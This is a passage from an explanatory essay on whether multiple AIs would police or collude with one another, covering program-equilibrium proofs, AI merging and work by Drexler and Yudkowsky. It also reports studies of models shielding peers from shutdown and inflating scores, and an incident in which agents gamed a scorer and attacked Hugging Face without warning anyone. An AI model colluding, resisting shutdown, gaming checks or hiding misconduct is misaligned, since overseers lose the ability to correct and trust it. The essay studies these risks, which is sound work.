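| □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*) | From the two lines above |
| *A* and *B* | Löb's theorem, taking φ to be "*A* and *B*" |

Neither program has to go first. Each searches for a piece of mathematics about the two programs, and this table shows that it exists.

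LaVictoire and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who proved it in an unpublished 2012 draft. Since the proof depends only on what the programs do, FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also use different axioms, provided the axioms have enough in common. Cousin it's *AI cooperation in practice* gives a similar proof for two programs that each look for a proof that both will make the same move.

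### Exploiting programs that always cooperate

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would get 3 points instead of 2 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues designed PrudentBot to get the extra point. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

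The second proof needs an extra axiom, which states that Peano arithmetic is consistent. To prove that FairBot would defect against a program that always defects, PrudentBot has to rule out FairBot finding a false proof that this program cooperates. The consistency of Peano arithmetic rules this out, but Kurt Gödel proved that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

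The table gives the points that the program in each row scores against the program in each column.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

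PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against every opponent here. Its designers defend its exploitation of unconditional cooperators with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold could reward the virus for not mutating into something worse by going out and spreading it, but nobody feels obliged to, because the virus would have behaved the same way regardless. The example is less reassuring if people are the unconditional cooperators, since someone who cooperated with AIs whatever they did would score 0 against PrudentBot.

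### Programs with limited time

FairBot as described can search for a proof forever, which no real computer can do. Critch limited it to proofs of at most *k* characters. If *k* is too small, two such programs find no proof and defect. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that the two programs cooperate once *k* is large enough. The result covers any two programs that each cooperate when they find a short enough proof that the other will, provided that each program's limit on proof length increases with the length of its opponent's code.

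Trying every possible text up to *k* characters would still take far too long. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 texts of just 100 characters. A practical version would need a good way to find proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, reasonably calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept.

The same logic can also stop programs from cooperating. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) show that some designs have the opposite outcome to the one people expect. Their analysis covers companies and other institutions as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws. Two programs that each cooperate unless they find a proof that the other will defect end up defecting against each other, even though this rule looks more generous than FairBot's. This follows because every line of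 the earlier table still holds when *A* and *B* stand for "the first defects" and "the second defects".

Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved what happens when this generous-looking program meets a FairBot with a length limit. They also wrote their theory in Lean, so a computer can check the proofs. If such a short match took researchers years to settle, AIs that could read each other's code perfectly might still have trouble predicting one another.

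### Proving which code an AI runs

These results assume that each program runs the code it shows, but an AI could show a harmless program and run another. Around 2008 Tim Freeman, who took part in online discussions of advanced AI, proposed a way for an AI to prove what it runs. Suppose A wants to convince B that it runs a certain program. A and B both check every stage as a new machine is built to run that program. A then gives the new machine everything it owns and shuts down, so B never has to find out what A's old code was.

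B has to know that A has handed everything over to its replacement. If A kept a hidden data centre running its old code, B would have an agreement with only part of A. Another problem is that whichever AI rebuilds itself first commits itself before the other does. They could solve this by writing the new code so that A's replacement keeps the agreement only once B has rebuilt itself too.

Going first can also be an advantage. A could rebuild itself as a program that demands 90% of a disputed resource and fights if refused, and prove this to B before B has committed to anything. If B then picks its best remaining option, it will accept 10%. B would be safer if A knew in advance that B always refused such demands, even if that meant war. But if both AIs commit to demands that can't both be met, they will fight.

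### Merging instead of trading

The programmer Wei Dai thought AIs might go further and merge into one. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), a message to the SL4 mailing list, starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but face agency costs, which arise when managers and staff serve their own interests rather than the owners'.

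Two AIs could merge by building a third, whose goal is a weighted average of theirs, and giving it all their information and assets. The new AI would have no staff with interests of their own, so there would be no continuing agency costs. The original AIs would have to check its goal only once, while building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI runs.

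Suppose trading uses up 3 units of two AIs' resources each year, while merging would use up 20 units once. Merging would save them resources overall within seven years, and AIs might expect to last for centuries. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton. No AI would need to attack or outgrow the others. A community like the one Goertzel and Pitt proposed would last only until its members learned to merge safely.

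Dai's argument leaves out a reason to stay separate. If the builders make a mistake in the new AI's goal, both original AIs lose everything, and neither is left to correct it. A cautious AI might prefer to stay separate and keep losing 3 units a year.

Dai also considered minds that couldn't merge but could rewrite themselves. They could all adopt one shared goal, with a trusted third party checking that each had done so. He noticed that this process might stop with two groups left, because nobody would remain to act as the third party.

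### Mergers that decision theory would call irrational

Two months later, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, found a problem with averaging goals. One AI wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each counts success as 1 and anything less as 0. They can't both succeed, but both would fail if they split the universe equally or fought a ruinous war.

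Suppose a merged AI would have a 51% chance of success if it pursued paperclips and a 50% chance if it pursued staples. If it maximised the average of the two goals, it would always choose paperclips. The staple AI would foresee this and refuse to merge. It would agree to a successor that tossed a coin between the goals, but that successor would succeed only 50.5% of the time. In standard decision theory, a gamble is worth the average of its possible results, so it can never be better than the best of them. A successor that preferred the coin toss would therefore be irrational by that standard, yet both AIs could agree to build it.

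Others in the discussion later suggested tossing the coin before building the successor, so that it would have a single ordinary goal. This works for the paperclips and staples, but Dai's second example involves a disagreement about facts.

Suppose two AIs find a locked safe. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which each AI values at 2 units, and each values the contents at 3. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Acting separately, each would pay to try its own, because it expects to gain 2.7 units. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 units from trying either one, and leave the safe shut. Each original AI would therefore expect to lose by merging. They could program the merged AI to try both combinations, but it would be acting against its own estimate of the odds.

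Dai concluded that standard decision theory describes individuals, while merged AIs might have to represent the beliefs and interests of groups. If he is right, a singleton formed by merger could behave more like a treaty than like a mind with one goal. If one of ten merging AIs cared about people, a treaty might reserve a tenth of all resources for that AI's purposes. A successor that maximised an average of the ten AIs' goals might leave people nothing, if the other goals gave more value per unit of resources.

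### The merge game

In 2009 Dai stopped relying on averaged goals and turned to cooperative game theory, which covers what each member of a coalition must receive to make joining worthwhile. He also argued that merging and reading each other's code amount to the same thing, because AIs that could prove their code to one another would probably all adopt the same decision procedure and could then be regarded as one machine in several places.

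Readers of his proposal turned it into a formal game. Each player submits a joint plan, which gives a move for every player, and a fallback move for itself. If the plans match, a joint machine carries them out; otherwise, each player makes its fallback move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players could submit the plan "both cooperate" with the fallback "defect". A player that submitted a different plan would then cause the other to defect, and would get at most 1 point instead of 2.

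They found that the merge game and the game in which programs read each other allow the same outcomes, namely those that give every player at least what it could secure alone. This supports Dai's claim, with one complication. A joint machine can toss a single coin to decide, say, who gets a prize that can't be divided. Two separate programs can do the same if each picks 0 or 1 at random and the first wins when the sum is even. But they have to pick at the same moment, because a program that saw the other's number before picking its own could choose the winner.

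A could also hand its assets to the joint machine without having to trust B. The AIs could program the machine to act for A alone if B failed to hand over its share, so A would lose nothing by going first.

### Agreeing on the terms

All these methods enforce an agreement, but the AIs still have to choose which agreement to enforce. Suppose two AIs dispute 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 20 of them, and each AI has an even chance of winning the rest, so each expects 40 from fighting. Any split between 40–60 and 60–40 is better for both than war. Code could enforce any of these splits, but the theory doesn't determine which one to pick.

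Now suppose A says it has a secret weapon that gives it a 75% chance of winning. If this is true, A expects 60 units from war and should refuse anything less. But A has reason to make this claim even if it is false. If B always gives in, it encourages more such claims, and if it never does, it will sometimes fight a war that both could have avoided. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states go to war mainly because they hide information or can't commit to a deal. Trustworthy code would let AIs commit to a deal, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal the information they hide.

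One suggestion is that B first binds itself to give A a larger share if an inspection confirms the weapon. But A reveals information just by admitting that it has a secret. Both sides might also have to disclose everything before either could trust the inspection, and by then they would nearly have merged.

### Faked code and unreadable networks

Freeman's method needs a factory that both AIs can watch and a way to be sure that neither has kept anything back. The LessWrong question *How could AIs see each other's source code?* points out that without these, an AI can easily send another some code but can't easily show that it is running that code, let alone that it will still be running it tomorrow. One reply suggests connecting instruments to the other AI's processor, copying its memory and reconstructing the program from it. This would require physical access, which a rival might not allow.

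Hardware attestation offers a partial substitute. Some processors can compute a fingerprint of the software they have loaded and sign it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Another AI can check the signature remotely, but it has to trust the manufacturer, and an owner with physical access may be able to extract the key. A valid signature also shows only what one chip is running, and the same owner could be running something else on a thousand others.

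The program that runs a present-day language model is short, but what the model does depends on billions of numbers set by training, and nobody knows how to prove much about their effects. A FairBot that met such a model would find no proof that it will cooperate and would defect, as it would against a person.

The copy test is easier to apply to these models, because comparing two files of numbers takes seconds and one company may run millions of copies of the same model. But users give those copies different instructions, and the test would have to compare the instructions too. An AI might instead decide to cooperate with a near-copy because the near-copy will probably make the same choice. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that philosophers disagree about this argument, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. They add that the debate gives designers little guidance on how to build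 AIs that reason either way.

### How much the AIs need to see

AIs may not need proofs if they can judge one another reasonably well. Suppose each program classifies its opponent as fair or as a cheat, and is right with probability *r*. Fair programs cooperate with those they classify as fair. When two fair programs meet, each averages 1 + *r* points. A program that always defects gets 3 points when the other misjudges it and 1 when it doesn't, an average of 3 − 2*r*. Being fair is at least as good as cheating if

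*1 + r ≥ 3 − 2r*,

so *r* must be at least 2/3. Being right two times in three is a far lower standard than a mathematical proof.

Duclaux and colleagues studied partial knowledge of this kind more generally. In their model, a program receives a set of probabilities for which program it faces. These can range from exact knowledge, as in Tennenholtz's game, to no information, as in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. In their experiments, greater transparency raised both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when programs with higher scores became more common.

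Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They collected 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked each model whether a given program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' descriptive names, and 84% when they scrambled nearly every name in the code. Models did much better when they reasoned step by step, and worse on programs that made random choices.

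These scores are well above two-thirds, but nobody had written the programs to deceive a reader. A program's behaviour is also easier to predict when its opponent always cooperates than when its opponent is reading its code.

### Language models that write programs for each other to read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs that played against each other and could read each other's code. After each ten-round match, both models saw the other's program and wrote a new one, ten times in all. The researchers told some models only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to deceive whenever it helped.

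The deceptive models tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones that regularly wrote code meant to mislead, yet they did not score much better than the others. Every type of model did best against the models told not to deceive, but exploited them only moderately.

The programs relied on reading the opponent's code mainly in the first set of matches. After that, the models mostly adapted to how the opponent had played, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple variants of Tit for Tat. This is weak evidence for Tennenholtz's idea, since Tit for Tat depends on repeated rounds and doesn't require reading any code. Single-round matches would have tested his idea more directly.

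The researchers also calculated which types would spread if higher scores produced more copies. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest models and a population of deceptive models were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mixture. In another game, where two players collect coloured coins on a grid and can take each other's, the models that maximised their scores took over. All the experiments had two players who saw each other's full code, and strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma are common in the text that models learn from.

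### The same openness for police and conspirators

Goertzel, Pitt and Omohundro wanted AGIs to read one another's minds or code so that they could recognise and stop one that was going wrong. The same ability would let two AGIs verify a promise not to report each other, and the FairBot proof applies equally to that promise.

Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat how much AIs can learn about one another as something a designer should control. In the example with *r*, a designer who wanted AIs to report each other would have to keep the AIs' accuracy at reading each other below two-thirds, but a designer who relied on them to notice one another's bad intentions would want that accuracy to be as high as possible.

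## Whether AIs would police one another or side together

A designer can limit how well AIs read one another only while the designer understands how they deal with each other. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a 2022 essay published by his institute, MIRI, Yudkowsky argued that superintelligent AIs would deal with one another in ways people couldn't follow, and that having several would then be no safer than having one.

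### Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences

In point 34 of the essay, Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals living alongside people. He thinks the natural result is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". They wouldn't need to dislike people. Two AIs that understand each other's code can each cooperate on condition that the other will, as FairBot does. People can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they would act the same way whether or not it meant to keep a bargain, and it would have no reason to keep one. Yudkowsky has also said that people who could understand a superintelligence that well wouldn't need twenty of them, because they could bargain with one.

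In point 35, Yudkowsky argues that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, even when people try to play them off against each other. Suppose people ask one AI to design microscopic machines and another to check the designs for danger. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer can't tell what the checker wants, but it can bind itself to share half the universe with any checker that approves its design. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve. Alternatively, the designer could hide in the design the code of a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between them. A superhuman checker would notice the code, but people would not.

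The example depends on people having little to offer. Suppose the checker values the whole universe at 100, and people can give it a reward worth 1 for an honest report. The deal offers it half the universe, worth 50, so approving the design is the better choice if the checker thinks the deal has more than a 2% chance of succeeding. Doubling the reward raises that threshold only to 4%, so people would do better to make the checker doubt the deal.

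### Drexler's conditions

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people can deliberately create that doubt. He made the argument in a 2019 report for Bostrom's institute, defended it against Yudkowsky in 2022, and later republished it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He describes a team of question-answering AIs in which some propose plans, others look for faults, and people choose. He assumes that any of the AIs might conspire and asks what would make a conspiracy fail.

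| | Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|---|
| **Numbers** | few AIs | many AIs |
| **Defectors** | a plot that works without everyone | a plot that fails if anyone stays out |
| **Likeness** | shared histories and goals | different histories and opposed goals |
| **Communication** | free contact between any two | a few limited channels |
| **Dealings** | repeated rounds, visible moves | single decisions, little visibility |
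| **Knowledge** | everyone knows the situation | AIs lack shared knowledge of it |

He thinks good engineers would choose most of the right-hand column anyway. They would want several independent proposals and critics with different aims, any one of which might expose a bad answer. They could also use fixed models that answer each question without remembering the last, so two AIs could not build trust as players do in a repeated game. A checker in such a system might be unable to tell whether a staple-maker's offer came from a real designer or from a test.

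Drexler says his argument doesn't assume limited intelligence. He claims only that some arrangements of superintelligent systems would prevent collusion, so a scenario in which other arrangements fail doesn't refute him. But this also makes the argument less reassuring, since somebody has to build the right arrangement and keep to it.

### Where they disagree

Yudkowsky's main answer in 2022 was that twenty entities much cleverer than people, all of which would do better by cooperating, would probably find a way to do so that nobody had thought to block. How much AIs gain from cooperating depends on their goals. Suppose people will switch off two AIs unless they take over together, after which they would toss a coin for control of everything. If each values winning at 1 and anything else at 0, the toss is worth 0.5 to each and being switched off is worth 0. But if one wants as many staples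 as possible and the other as few as possible, a win for either is worth 1 to it and −1 to its opponent. The toss is then worth 0 to both, no more than being switched off, so neither has any reason to join a plot.

The AIs' goals have to be almost exactly opposed. If losing is worth −0.8 instead of −1, the toss is worth 0.1 and the plot is attractive again. Yudkowsky granted that AIs with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but he didn't think present training methods let anyone control an AI's goals that precisely. Drexler's argument depends less on what the AIs ultimately want than on what they know and whom they can communicate with. It fails if superintelligent AIs can work out the missing information or find a communication channel that their builders overlooked.

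They also disagree about timing. Yudkowsky accepted that people might get fairly weak AGIs not to cooperate, and asked what those AGIs could do to stop someone else's stronger ones six months later. Drexler answered that they could plan and design defences, and that people who started first could put far more resources into building them than a later attacker could muster.

Bayesian Investor found Drexler's precautions affordable, but thought a typical software developer would take them only if worried about collusion. The post gave a 50% chance that the precautions would provide enough time to find a more stable solution. It also guessed that AIs at roughly human level would cooperate poorly, since evolution had strongly selected people for understanding one another and nobody would train AIs that way.

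Drexler's argument gives little support to the kind of AGI society Goertzel and Pitt wanted. Its members would have similar ethics, look into one another's minds and live together indefinitely, all of which would make collusion easier. Drexler's systems police one another because they know little and rarely meet, whereas Goertzel and Pitt's would do so because they care about the same things.

### When the police resemble the suspects

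An AI that shares another's values can recognise when the other departs from them, and is more likely to care. But if the two had the same training, they may also have the same blind spots. The more their errors overlap, the less the second model helps as a check.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues measured how often more than 350 language models made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors than others. So did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

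Models may also be able to recognise their own writing. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng (2024) asked models to distinguish their own summaries of news articles from those written by people or other models. GPT-4 was right nearly three times in four, without any training for the task. Models that were better at recognising their own writing also rated it more highly, a bias that makes them less reliable judges.

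In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a model can pass a trait to a related model through data in which people can't detect it. They instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12% before training. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models did not share the same starting point. This suggests that limiting AIs to harmless-looking messages is a weaker barrier between copies of the same model than between unrelated models, though the experiment involved training and doesn't show that two running AIs could communicate secretly this way.

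### Prices that rise without an agreement

Economists have tested a mild form of collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without agreeing to. In one model market with two firms, each unit costs 1 to make. Firms that compete normally charge about 1.47, and a single owner of both would charge about 1.92. A firm earns 0.22 a round if both compete, 0.34 if both charge 1.92, and 0.41 if it cuts its price to 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.92. The firms are therefore in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and customers are the outsiders who would like both to defect.

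In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market by trial and error. The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned towards their earlier prices. This response suggests collusion, because programs that overcharged only because they had learned badly would have no reason to punish a price cut.

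Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with pairs of agents running on GPT-4. For 300 rounds, each agent saw past prices and its own profits, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers instructed the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating with the competitor. Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions, and rose further with a warning against harming profitability than with a reminder that a lower price sells more. The agents often expressed concern in their notes about starting a price war.

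The agents cooperated in this way without being able to talk to each other. But the set-up had nearly everything in Drexler's left-hand column: two sellers, the same model in both, visible moves and hundreds of rounds. The agents were also serving their owners faithfully, at customers' expense, whereas an AI that hid another's misconduct from the people employing both would be betraying those people.

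Agents that can talk to one another may go further and agree to collude. In early 2026 the company Andon Labs had AIs run competing vending machines in a simulation, with instructions to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three competitors to fix prices. A person given those instructions might have done the same, so the result is better evidence of what the AI would do for its owner than of loyalty among AIs.

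### Shielding another AI

Yujin Potter, Nicholas Crispino and colleagues came closer to testing such loyalty in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). They tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese companies. Each model did an ordinary office task and learned along the way that an AI it had dealt with before faced shutdown. Nobody asked it to protect the other AI.

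All seven models sometimes protected another AI from being shut down, for example by inflating its score or changing the settings that would shut it down. Google's Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown almost every time when the other AI had been helpful to it, and 15% of the time when the other AI had been uncooperative. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31% of the time when it knew of another AI, and rarely otherwise. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes argued to the user that shutting the other AI down would be unethical.

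An AI that objects openly has not colluded with anyone, since people can hear the objection and overrule it. The worrying models are the ones that quietly changed settings. But the scenarios resemble a familiar kind of story, and a model may behave as a character in that story would. The experiment also offered no reward for honesty and no penalty for shielding another AI, and people could supply both. It still shows that AIs can side with each other without a proof about each other's code or any prospect of repayment.

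### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a far larger group of AIs sided with one another without a scripted scenario. OpenAI was testing how well its AIs could break into software, and from 8 July it launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI called highly persistent. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and many of the agents assigned to them looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway.

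Two METR staff members and a scientist from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that the agents found a way to write to one another on a shared message board. By 13 July about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

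The agents organised themselves quickly. One agent handed out work to hundreds of others, and 9 of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received tasks that traced back to it. It appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tests. One recruiter urged an agent to go ahead, arguing that the agent had no score left to lose and could save hundreds of others.

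Repeated-game theory would not have predicted this, because an agent about to finish its run cannot be repaid or punished later. The agents also had no proofs about each other's code. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents joined in because they thought the research would be broadly useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. The investigators quote one agent that concluded another was probably uploading malicious files and refused to take any part. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes a more typical doubter, which wrote "We should obey collective" and tried to delay, but the others apparently convinced it to run an experiment that would make it fail.

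According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer based on METR's data, agents asked themselves in at least twenty transcripts whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating. Three considered warning people, but METR found no evidence that any of the 1,200 agents tried to.

The agents regulated one another with signals they developed, such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, but they used them to manage shared tools and keep out of each other's way. Omohundro's point that members can enforce a bad social contract as firmly as a good one applies here, since the agents could restrain a member but mostly used that ability to serve the common project.

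None of the 1,200 agents gave a warning, which is informative even though it is a single event. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of no alarms would have been about six in a million. Even at 0.25%, it would have been only 5%. So either each agent was very unlikely to warn anyone, or the agents were so alike that their 1,200 decisions amounted to only a handful of independent ones. In both cases, Hanson's argument that a large plot can't stay secret doesn't hold for AIs like these.

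There are two reasons not to read too much into the silence. First, the agents were supposed to have no contact, so presumably nobody had told them to watch for misconduct or how to report it. Second, they were trying to fool an automated scorer, not to escape human authority. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that planned to falsify their records meant to deceive the scorer and never mentioned deceiving people.

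The evidence has gaps. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, which left out a small fraction of the agents' communication. OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication, though the investigators said it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI also set the terms and limited the inquiry to the week of the attack. OpenAI's own report, which covers two months in less depth, called the episode the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

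Most of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion were present. The agents came from one company and shared much of their training. They could write to anyone on the board and see what others had done, and the attack could go ahead without the few who stayed out. Only the number of agents should have made collusion harder, but it didn't. The attack therefore isn't evidence against the arrangement Drexler recommends, but it shows how easily AIs can depart from it. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents from communicating, which would have done the most to prevent the attack.

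It also undercuts the guess that AIs near human level would cooperate poorly. Yudkowsky expected superintelligences to collude because they could verify each other's commitments. These agents were much weaker and colluded while verifying very little.

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes another group of agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's and left about 18,000 posts on an old German-language wiki. While working on a timed task that involved looking things up on the web, they shared answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers who found the posts think this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. They could see the agents' posts but not their reasoning, so they could say less about motives.

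### The same model as investigator

The investigators couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and it helped them reconstruct the attack in detail. Copies of the same model had therefore both joined the attack and, in a different role, helped expose it. This supports Drexler's view that an AI's role and information matter as well as its character.

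Hjalmar Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysts were "very credulous" and often swayed by the reasoning of the agents they were studying. According to Mother Jones, the investigators also wrote that they had noticed no specific lies from GPT-5.6 Sol but weren't confident they would have detected one. Ryan Greenblatt, a scientist at Redwood, saw no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expected that to change with later models.

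An AI analyst may be credulous because it is similar to the AI it is investigating and is persuaded by arguments it would have made itself. Credulity could also be a weakness of all current models. Giving the same transcripts to models from other companies and counting their mistakes would help distinguish these explanations, and would show whether people gain much by using an unrelated AI as the investigator.

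### Observations that would favour each side

A fair test would give agents a clear and safe way to report misconduct, let them discover another agent breaking the rules, and count the reports. The reporting rate needed to make a report likely depends on the number of witnesses. If each of 100 witnesses independently has a 5% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one reports is more than 99%. At 0.25%, the highest rate comfortably consistent with the lack of reports in July, that chance is about 22%.

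Policing would look promising if agents often reported misconduct without being specifically told to watch for it, even when the other agent had helped them, and if the reporting rate held steady or rose as models became more capable. It would also help if agents still reported misconduct when it lowered their own scores, since some reasoning models in the public-goods games were less willing to give up points to punish cheats.

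Collusion would look more likely if agents stayed silent despite having an easy way to report, or if more capable models became better at hiding their exchanges instead of exposing other agents. The clearest sign would be AIs with different goals making a bargain at the expense of the people they work for, and keeping it even when one of them could gain by breaking it. The agents in July had nearly identical aims, so they had little to bargain over.

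All these results need to be tested in groups that mix models from different companies, because much of the present evidence comes from copies or close relatives of one model. The agents on OpenAI's message board ran on models from a single company, as did both sellers in the GPT-4 price experiment. Some of their behavior probably wouldn't carry over to groups of rival models. Hidden signals like those Cloud and colleagues found depend on the models sharing a starting point, and in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, models from different companies consistently treated the same opponents differently. An AI built by a competitor might also have instructions that reward it for exposing the others.

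Other parts seem likely to carry over to AGIs. Models trained on data from five countries would still have learned from much of the same internet, and the seven models that shielded another AI came from six companies. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that models' errors become more alike as the models improve, whoever builds them, so a rival firm's AGI might be a less independent check than a rival firm's chatbot today.

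## Whether competition among many AGIs would wear away their values

Rival companies' AGIs would check one another better if they differed, but differences also let some grow faster than others. AGIs that don't look after people could end up with almost everything if they grow faster than those that do, even without breaking a law or conspiring.

Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* describes this danger. It argues against the belief that evolution tends to produce more valuable forms of life, and gives two examples of how it might not. In the first, people run their minds on computers and replace one mental skill after another with standard modules that work better, until no conscious mind remains. Society could still be rich and technologically advanced, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. In the second, minds stay conscious but give up art, jokes and play, because rivals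 who only work would otherwise outgrow them. Bostrom thought people may have evolved such pastimes partly to show off abilities that are hard to fake. Minds that could inspect one another directly would have no need to show off.

The spread of farming may be a precedent. Judging from their bones, the first farmers in several regions were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them. But an acre of crops fed far more people than an acre of wild land, so farmers multiplied and took most of the good land, whether or not their lives were better.

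### How far behind a caring AGI would fall

Suppose two AGIs start equal. One reinvests everything it gains, and the other spends a share *c* of its growth on people and reinvests the rest. While the first doubles *n* times, the second doubles only (1 − *c*)*n* times, so the first ends up larger by a factor of

*2^(cn)*.

If *c* is 10%, the factor after 100 doublings is 2^10, or about 1,000. If *c* is 1%, it is 2.

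A hundred doublings may never happen, since they would multiply an AGI's resources by about 10^30. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much, so 44 doublings of energy use would use all of the Sun's output. By then the rival would be 21 times as large as the AGI that spent 10%, and 1.4 times as large as one that spent 1%.

Growth beyond the Sun means travelling to other stars. Colonists who spread at a fixed speed fill a volume that grows with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any steady doubling. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues more generally that colonisation and reproduction can't be exponential, because each entity takes up space. More efficient machines would get more from each watt and add some doublings, but efficiency probably has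 physical limits too.

### Competition at a frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Robin Hanson (1998) modelled a wave of "seeds" that settle around stars, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. He thought he could predict how colonists at the frontier would behave without knowing what they wanted. If nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled places, only colonists who keep up the highest sustainable average speed will stay near the leading edge.

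Suppose one group of colonists spends ten extra years at each star on something other than making seeds. After 10,000 stars it is 100,000 years behind, and faster colonists have taken everything ahead of it. It can keep the places it has already settled, if it can defend them.

This result depends on property rights, which Hanson also relied on to protect people from AIs. Where every resource has an owner and courts enforce ownership, an AGI that grows slowly ends up with a smaller share of the total but keeps what it has. Where resources go to whoever arrives first, it also loses the chance to grow later. Most land and power stations on Earth have owners, but most new markets and orbits around the Sun don't.

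In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a group, but on larger scales they compete with little coordination, which lets biologists predict much from selection alone.

### Whether natural selection applies to AIs

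Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that selection would shape AIs long before any of them left Earth. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: a population must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others.

None of the conditions involves genes, and Hendrycks gave web browsers as a non-biological example. Microsoft could use its monopoly to protect Internet Explorer, but users left it for better browsers. Microsoft's replacement for it uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

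AIs seem to meet all three conditions. Companies and armies will want AIs specialised for their own purposes, which creates variation. Developers reuse the designs, data and training methods that worked last time, so new models resemble old ones even when trained from scratch. And customers adopt some models far more than others.

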